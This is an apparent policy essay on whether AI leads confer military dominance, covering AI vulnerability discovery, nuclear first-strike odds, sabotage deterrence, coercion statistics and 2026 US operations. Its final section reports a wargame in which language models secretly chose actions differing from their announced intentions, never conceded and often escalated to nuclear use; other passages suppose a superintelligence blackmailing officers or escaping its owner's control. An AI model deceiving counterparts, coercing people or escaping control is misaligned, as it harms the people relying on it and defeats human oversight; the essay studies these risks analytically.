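In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners, and to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before similar models spread. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known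 for its security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations.

Repairs have been much slower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the project had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. Anthropic's public register listed 5,276 of them as real and distinct, and only 217, or about 4%, as fixed. Four weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 repairs among 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. Part of the delay came before repairs could start, because Anthropic had too few people to check what its models found.

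These numbers support the worry that AI can find flaws faster than people fix them, but they probably overstate the military danger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws. Volunteers also maintain much of the world's open-source software, whereas Anthropic can order its own engineers to make repairs. It fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though these may have been easier to fix. An army could also order repairs to software it controls, but it would have more difficulty fixing a 30-year-old radar that it cannot take out of service.

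The head start helps defenders only to the extent that they finish repairs before rivals have similar models. Chinese models are two to nine months behind, so defenders have little time. The head start also favors some countries over others. Most of the launch partners were American, and Anthropic presented the new cyber capabilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". An American agency with access to the same model could use those months to look for flaws in Chinese networks. But when partners repair software used worldwide, such as Linux, they also protect China.

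AI also makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives this as the reason Anthropic is cutting its disclosure period for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. For the same reason, a government that saves flaws for a war may find them fixed before it can use them. Suppose it must disable ten networks at once and knows one secret flaw in each. If the enemy has a 5% chance each month of finding and fixing each flaw, the chance that all ten still work is about 60% after one month and 5% after six.

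AI could help the attacker by finding spare flaws in each network. With three separate flaws per network, the attacker's chance of still having a way into all ten after six months rises to 83%. But if the defender's own AI raised its monthly chance of fixing each flaw from 5% to 20%, the attacker's chance would fall below 1%, even with three flaws per network. A large AI lead could therefore make a cyber first strike possible for a time, but the attacker would have to strike soon and would need other weapons to make the result last.

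### What a disarming nuclear strike needs

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first blow to retaliate. To take that away, an attacker would have to locate and destroy missile silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers at nearly the same moment, since any warning would give the remaining forces time to act. Silos are the easiest to find because they don't move, but a government that sees missiles coming can fire its own before they arrive. The attacker would then have to intercept whatever the enemy launched.

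Suppose a country has 200 warheads on forces designed to survive an attack. A first strike destroys 95% of them, which leaves ten. Missile defenses stop 80% of those, and two still arrive. In general, the number that arrive is the number of warheads times the share that survive the strike times the share that get past the defenses.

Two is an average, so the table also gives the chance that at least one warhead arrives, assuming each arrives or fails to arrive independently of the others.

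| Destroyed by the first strike | Survivors intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 2 | 87% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.1 | 10% |

Even in the last row, an attacker that did almost everything right would run a one-in-ten risk of losing a city. The other side could also raise the average in that row from 0.1 to 1 by building up from 200 warheads to 2,000.

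In reality, the warheads on one submarine survive or sink together. Suppose the 200 warheads were on ten submarines with 20 each, and the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each submarine. It would sink all ten 60% of the time, a much better chance of complete success than if each warhead's survival were independent. But failure would be worse, because missing just one submarine would leave 20 warheads, and about four would get past defenses that stopped 80%.

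The interception rate also depends on how many decoys the other side sends. If ten surviving warheads travel with 50 convincing decoys, a defender with 48 perfect interceptors can destroy 80% of the 60 objects, and on average two warheads arrive. If the other side sends 110 decoys, the same interceptors can destroy only 40% of the 120 objects, and on average six warheads arrive.

Fearon stresses that nobody could test such an operation beforehand. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work together on the first try. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each was 99.9% reliable, all would work only 37% of the time. Backups could improve those odds, but leaders would still be relying on a simulation of an event that had never happened. An AI system might estimate a 99% chance of success, and they would have no good way to check that estimate.

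### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is safe as long as the attacker's information about its position is out of date. If a weapon arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, a launcher that can travel at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. If the delay fell to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 79 square kilometers. A submarine moving at 10 km an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 181,000 square kilometers after a day without contact. AI that could recognize targets immediately and keep following them would greatly help an attacker.

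Some researchers expect nuclear forces to become much harder to hide. In 2017, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in the journal International Security that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making these forces increasingly vulnerable. In 2020, Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s, and doubted that submarines' countermeasures would keep up. AI was only part of what these researchers considered, and the 2050s are still decades away.

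Edward Geist reached the opposite conclusion in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book about AI and nuclear war that Fearon draws on. Geist argues that the difficulty of combining data from many sensors could prevent a splendid first strike even if the attacker had quantum computers. Approximate methods may be good enough in conventional war, but an attacker that located 95% of the launchers would still face retaliation from the rest.

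Public evidence does not settle the matter, because navies keep their best detection methods secret. Countries could also retaliate without relying on submarines hidden in the open ocean. Fearon mentions a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Qinghai Lake and Russia in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses could not stop. A desperate government might smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy country in advance. Such measures could restore deterrence, but some would make accidents and theft more likely.

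### Could a large enough lead defeat these countermeasures?

Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would open a gap too wide for the weaker side's nuclear weapons to close. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he writes that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. Whatever the objection, a proponent can answer it by imagining a stronger machine. If the weaker side could isolate its command network, the proponent can reply that a superintelligence would blackmail the officers who run it. If the weaker side could smuggle bombs past a perfect missile shield, the reply is that the superintelligence would find the smugglers.

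Fearon therefore looks for things that no machine could do. For example, if a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, AI cannot predict the result because it lacks the information. Fearon concedes that AI able to control enemy leaders' minds would defeat his countermeasures, but he considers this fanciful.

Fearon shows that a disarming strike would be very hard, but he cannot prove it will always be impossible. Aschenbrenner's case requires the lead to last long enough for the leading country to build and deploy the sensors, drones and interceptors. Its rival would probably notice some of this and could respond with decoys, extra warheads or new ways to deliver them, most of which do not require superintelligence.

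Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. A weaker state might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A country that seemed close to being able to disarm its rival could then face a higher risk of nuclear war than before it had the lead.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

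A country that expects to lose its deterrent has the reason Powell described to attack preventively. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that this danger could be made a source of stability. They expected great powers to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centers. If every government knew this, none would have much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

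The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A country can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It must therefore know how close its rival is, but labs can keep their best models private. The country may also have to sabotage its rival more than once. If the rival is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by four, it is still two months ahead, and it will probably protect its next data center better.

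Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a large strike on American or Chinese data centers could start a major war, which makes the threat hard to believe. A small or deniable attack is easier to carry out but may achieve little. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American research, and could instead prefer to copy the results and try to use them faster.

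In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay that answers critics of MAIM, argues that capable states would be tempted to sabotage a rival whether or not anyone made it official policy, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn that temptation into a form of deterrence. This is a fair reply to critics who think the danger would disappear if nobody talked about it. But stable deterrence requires clear limits and reliable information about what the other side is building, as well as the temptation to attack.

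### Does a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence also gives a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished, and might choose a limited attack in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The last condition fits the United States and China fairly well at present, but it also means that neither can count on winning.

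An AI system powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and racing to build it leaves less time to make it safe. If the owner did keep control, a few people would have enormous power at home, which could end the democracy the country was trying to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate the difference with made-up scores, suppose each of two countries gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each would then rather hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that raced alone would get more than 4, so each would race whatever it expected the other to do.

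A leader who expected to control superintelligence and win quickly might well value racing alone above 4, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust also depends on inspections. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND collection as Mueller, are much less hopeful about arms control for AI, because civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often look identical. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to see a country's economic and military secrets.

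If superintelligence would not give anyone a decisive advantage, a rival would have less reason to attack, but there would also be less reason to race. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American effort to get there first could provoke China to compete.

### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, start from the possibility that nobody can stop the AI race or be sure of winning it. They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacks on it would achieve less, and would prepare ways to counter new AI weapons as rivals developed them. The plan would work at any pace of AI progress and aims to avoid disaster and keep options open.

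Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection describes the main drawbacks of relying on defense. A country has to pay for most of it in advance, and extra security can slow its own research. An AI industry also has many weak points, including power lines, chip factories, software and staff. Protecting most of them may achieve little if the attacker can target one that is still exposed. And if AI progressed as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a new weapon might appear before anyone had prepared a counter to it.

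Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, because sabotage can deter a race only if AI projects are vulnerable, and Frelinger and Mueller want to make them harder to disrupt. A rival that was losing its ability to interrupt American research might feel less secure, and might attack before the new protections were complete.

Protecting nuclear forces has fewer of these side effects. Submarines that are harder to find and command networks that are harder to break into make retaliation more certain without helping their owner win the AI race. Protecting these forces also gives both sides less reason to sabotage each other's laboratories, because a country that can still retaliate has less to fear from finishing second.

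## Check whether a much weaker side gives in

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they cannot threaten a great power's cities in return. If clear superiority makes opponents yield without fighting, these countries should yield most readily. Political scientists have collected about two hundred military threats from 1918 to 2001, and the targets refused more often than they complied.

### How often threats succeed

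In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), the political scientist Todd Sechser lists 210 cases in which one state demanded that another make a real change, such as withdrawing troops or handing over land, and threatened force if it refused. The list excludes warnings not to do something, which are deterrence, and threats between countries already at war. A threat succeeds if the target does what the challenger mainly wanted. The American threat to Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, even though the coalition later freed Kuwait by force.

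| Kind of threat | Number | Obeyed in full |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| All other threats | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilized or displayed its forces | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger made no such display | 48 | 13% |

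Threats accompanied by displays of force succeeded more often, as Fearon's argument about costly signals would suggest, but threats from stronger states did not. Military spending is a crude measure of strength, because it counts a state that spends 10% more than its target the same as one that spends ten times as much. But a nuclear monopoly is a very large lead, and only six of the 33 threats backed by one succeeded.

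*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, applied a stricter test to the same threats. It counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger used any force. States with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. After accounting for conventional strength, the stakes and displays of force, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but it gives no sign that they help.

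The two also looked at territorial disputes, including those in which no one had made an open threat. Nuclear states won concessions 35% of the time and other states 36%, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of their book.

A threat to use nuclear weapons over a border dispute is hard to believe, because a nuclear attack would destroy the disputed city and the attacker would face outrage and perhaps sanctions. Better drones and targeting software could help an army take the city, so a threat based on AI may be easier to believe. But it would resemble the conventional threats in the table, which also often failed.

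### Why a weak state refuses

A state that gives in once may face another demand. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that targets refuse partly to protect their reputations, and that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much targets care about reputation.

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser works through this logic with a model of two disputes in a row. As in the earlier bargaining example, suppose country A has a 60% chance of winning a war over something worth 100. If B would lose 30 by fighting, war is worth 10 to B, so B would concede up to 90 in a single dispute. But A does not know how much B would lose by fighting. If B were tougher and would lose only 10, A could get at most 70.

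Suppose a second dispute may follow, and B values it half as much as the first. If B concedes 90, A learns that B is weak and demands 90 again. B gets 10 now and half of 10 later, or 15 in all. If B fights, A concludes that it is tough and demands only 70 next time. B then gets 10 from the war and half of 30 later, or 25 in all. B therefore fights over a demand it would have accepted if it expected no others. To avoid war, A would have to lower its first demand to 80.

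In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland and military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The three Baltic countries agreed, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer. Finland fought and eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for, but it stayed independent, and the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Clear superiority brought surrender without a fight in three of these four cases, but the annexations that followed give the next country a good reason to refuse.

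A threat therefore works better with a believable promise to stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) treats both as equally necessary. Sechser adds that a challenger can compensate the target for its loss of reputation by asking for less or offering something in return. This supports Amodei's idea of combining military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, provided that the rival trusts the leading side to keep sharing them.

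Strength can also lead a challenger to ask for too much. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is the tougher kind, which will concede 70 points but not 90. If A loses 10 points by fighting a war, demanding 90 brings it 66 on average, so A does better to ask for 70 and avoid war. If robots reduce that loss to 2, the same demand brings 70.8 on average. Because a failed threat would now hurt A less, it asks for 90, which raises the chance of war from zero to 60% for an average gain of less than one point.

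Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain blames the low cost of force, but for a different reason. *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), a summary of the book *Cheap Threats*, argues that the United States has made war cheap for itself by relying on volunteers, contractors, borrowed money and weapons that strike from a distance. A cheap threat does not show that the United States cares much about the outcome. The target believes the United States will bomb, but expects it to give up when the next step becomes expensive. Pfundstein Chamberlain finds this reasoning in Saddam Hussein's decisions and in those of Muammar Qaddafi, who held out against the air campaign over Libya in 2011.

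The statistics behind this argument are weak. The book compares a success rate of 55% during the Cold War with 25% afterward, but Sechser's review, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, notes that the two periods contain only 19 cases between them. Three of the six Cold War successes are doubtful. In 1970, for instance, Syrian tanks left Jordan because of breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, not because of American ships. If those three cases are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%.

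Sechser also thinks the argument has the problem backwards. If using force really demanded little of the United States, a target would have no reason to expect it to stop. Bombing demands little, but occupying a country demands a lot. President Obama had publicly ruled out sending an army, so Qaddafi did not have to guess whether one would come.

AI could make a much weaker side more likely to give in if it made occupation easier to sustain. A state that could patrol a conquered city with robots for ten years, losing few lives and spending little money, could credibly threaten to do so. AI that only improves air strikes would leave the target with the same reason to hold out. The long insurgency in Iraq after 2003 suggests that occupation would be much harder to automate than air strikes.

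The weaker side also usually has more at stake, because it is defending something it already has, often its territory or its government, while the challenger wants something new. Perkovich cites psychological research showing that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. But higher stakes do not explain every refusal. North Korea kept the crew of the USS Pueblo in 1968, and Iran kept the American embassy hostages in 1979, although neither country's survival depended on keeping its captives. Sechser and Fuhrmann count both as cases in which American threats failed even though the United States had more at stake.

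If the stronger side demanded that the weaker side shut down an AI program, both might think their survival was at stake. The stronger side would then be more willing to carry out its threat than stronger sides were in most of these cases.

### Disputes about the data

A list of threats leaves out opponents who gave way before anyone threatened them, a problem it shares with the wars in the record of earlier offsets. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) points out that almost nothing in the list predicts success, and that some versions of the analysis even make weakness look like an advantage. He concludes that Sechser's rules for classifying cases favor weak states. His own study, which uses an older list of international crises, found that the side with more nuclear weapons won more often.

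That older list counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, even though the United States had to fight to win it. An assessor who wants to know whether an opponent will yield without fighting therefore needs Sechser's definition. Sechser and Fuhrmann also report that about 85% of the crises in the older list contain no coercive threat.

*Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014), by Kroenig and two colleagues, reanalyzed Sechser's data. Since 1945, nuclear states had succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts at coercion and other states in 16 of 69, which is about the same rate. But nuclear states attempted coercion far more often, about once in every 1,000 opportunities compared with once in 16,000 for other states, so they succeeded about 14 times as often per opportunity. No nuclear state had ever threatened a country with a larger nuclear arsenal.

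Both findings can be true, because a strong state may get its way more often over the years by making more threats, even though each threat is likely to fail. Someone who wants to know whether a particular opponent will surrender should look at the less encouraging figure, the success rate per threat.

*Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) praises the nuclear book but raises further doubts. States that build nuclear weapons may have more dangerous enemies or greater ambitions than other states, so their threats might have failed even more often without the weapons. It can also be unclear who is coercing whom. In 1962, the United States made the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but the Soviet Union also got the United States to remove missiles from Turkey. Only 19 cases involved an open nuclear threat. The rest may be as poor a test of nuclear weapons as directing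 traffic is of the gun in an officer's holster.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) raises the objection that matters most for AI. In most crises, a government can see how strong its opponent is and back out early. Those that stay in think they can cope, so the balance of forces no longer predicts who will win. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to back out, and Downes and Glaser expect the balance of forces to matter more. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the overall success rate of nuclear coercion at 30%.

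One of their cases is Japan in 1945, which had not planned for the atomic bomb when it entered the war. A sudden leap in military AI could put a government in a similar position, and Sechser's averages might then understate the chance that it would give in. But Japan surrendered only after the United States had destroyed its fleet, burned most of its large cities and shown that the atomic bomb worked by dropping two, and after the Soviet Union had also attacked.

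### The raid on Caracas

Around two in the morning on January 3, 2026, American helicopters landed special forces at the compound of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The troops seized Maduro and his wife and were back over the sea about two and a half hours later. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 150 aircraft took part. The aircraft bombed air defenses while cyber and electronic warfare units helped clear the way. No Americans died. Cuba said 32 of its personnel were killed, and Venezuelan officials put the total death toll at about 100.

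AI's role is much less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation, through the software company Palantir, but public reports did not establish what Claude did. It could have summarized intelligence or helped with planning. American forces also had stealth aircraft, a source close to Maduro, and months to rehearse on a copy of the compound. Nothing made public suggests that the raid would have failed without AI.

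Like Saddam in 2003, Maduro did not give in to a far stronger opponent that had made its demand clear. The United States had been gathering ships and aircraft in the Caribbean since the previous summer, and President Trump had pressed Maduro to leave the country, but he stayed.

The government Maduro left behind was more cooperative. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over, and Trump warned that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not do what he wanted. Within weeks, her government had released political prisoners and opened the oil industry to more private investment. Most of Venezuela's army had not fought and was still intact, but its leaders chose not to continue the conflict.

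Along with Azerbaijan's one-day victory in Karabakh in 2023, this is one of the best recent examples of a weaker side giving in quickly. But it gave in only after an attack. Threats alone had failed against the man who had the most to lose. The demands were also easier to accept than a demand for the whole government to go, because they left most of the ruling group in office.

### The war with Iran

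Eight weeks later, on February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a larger opponent. The United States had sent two aircraft carriers to the region and demanded strict limits on Iran's nuclear program. Iran had negotiated but had not accepted the American terms, even though American and Israeli aircraft had bombed it heavily eight months earlier. On the first day, the attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and Iran kept fighting. In early March, Trump demanded unconditional surrender, but Iran did not surrender.

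AI had a larger reported role here than in Venezuela. American commanders said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The Washington Post, the Maven targeting system, working with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that his forces were using AI to sort through data, but said people made the final decisions about what to hit.

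American forces averaged about 330 strikes a day over the whole war. Software can help staff prepare that many targets, but it cannot make a government surrender after losing them, and the extra speed did little to bring about a surrender in this war.

Speed also makes errors in the data more dangerous. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people had died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. The military had apparently relied on old information. Early reports did not establish whether AI had helped choose the target. People made such mistakes long before AI, but a system that ranks hundreds of targets a day leaves them less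 time to notice an outdated record.

Iran launched 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, or about 56 missiles and 113 drones a day. According to Scharre's Foreign Affairs article, these weapons destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven US service members. Most of the drones were simple, and many followed a route that Iran had set before launch. If each drone cost $35,000, all 4,400 cost about $154 million, which would buy fewer than 40 Patriot interceptors at about $4 million each.

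Defenders used cheaper weapons against many of the drones, but they needed their best interceptors for the ballistic missiles. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated after the ceasefire that the United States had used roughly half of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Before the war, American factories made only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year. A better targeting system could help destroy launchers before they fired, but it could not replace the interceptors.

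Iran also had a way to hurt its opponents without defeating their forces. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, along Iran's southern coast. Iranian attacks and threats stopped most of the traffic, and the price of oil rose above $100 a barrel. Iran could do this without controlling the sea, because it only had to make shipowners and insurers think that a voyage was too risky.

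The fighting stopped on April 8. Talks in Pakistan a few days later ended without an agreement, and the United States began to blockade Iranian ports. More than two months after the ceasefire, Iran still controlled the strait.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called the war an overwhelming victory. The official case rests on what American forces destroyed, including much of Iran's navy, its missile launchers and its arms industry. Scharre agrees that the United States dominated the skies, but he credits traditional airpower and concludes that it had not achieved its objectives. According to the summary of a July interview with him, Foreign Affairs' *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026), Iran appeared to have come out ahead. John Arquilla, a retired professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, titled an August essay in Noema "The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling".

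These accounts measure different things. Iran's losses may keep it weaker for years, which would be a real military gain for the United States. But the claim about AI is that the weaker side will yield or become unable to resist, and Iran did neither. Killing its leader on the first day did not have the effect that removing Maduro had in Venezuela. One likely reason is that Trump had urged Iranians to overthrow their government, so Khamenei's successors had little reason to think giving in would save them.

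Venezuela and Iran had nothing comparable to Maven, so the American lead in military AI was about as large as any state is likely to have over an opponent today. That made both cases favorable tests of the claim, although the AI was far less capable than the superintelligence Aschenbrenner has in mind. A war against China would be a much harder test.

### Language models that never conceded

If governments relied on AI for advice in a crisis, how readily the AI compromised could also matter. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One country had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces.

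In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and eight of them were concessions. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew what had happened.

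No model chose a concession, even a minimal one. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times, about 7% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games, and threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Only one model, Gemini, deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

The models also misjudged each other's resolve. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. It thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it became far more aggressive when it was about to lose for good. A leader who expects a losing opponent to give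 in could make the same mistake as Claude.

These results are weak evidence about how governments behave. Real targets obeyed 41% of the threats in Sechser's list, but no model ever conceded in the simulation. Every game ended with a winner, which gave the models less reason to compromise than two governments have. The models also had no cities to lose and no voters or generals to answer to. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, and they might play differently. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what is known about human decisions.

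The experiment is more directly relevant to the advice leaders might get. If a weaker country's government asked a model like these whether to accept an ultimatum, the model might recommend refusing even when the terms were better than war. The stronger country's model might meanwhile predict that the weaker country was about to give in.
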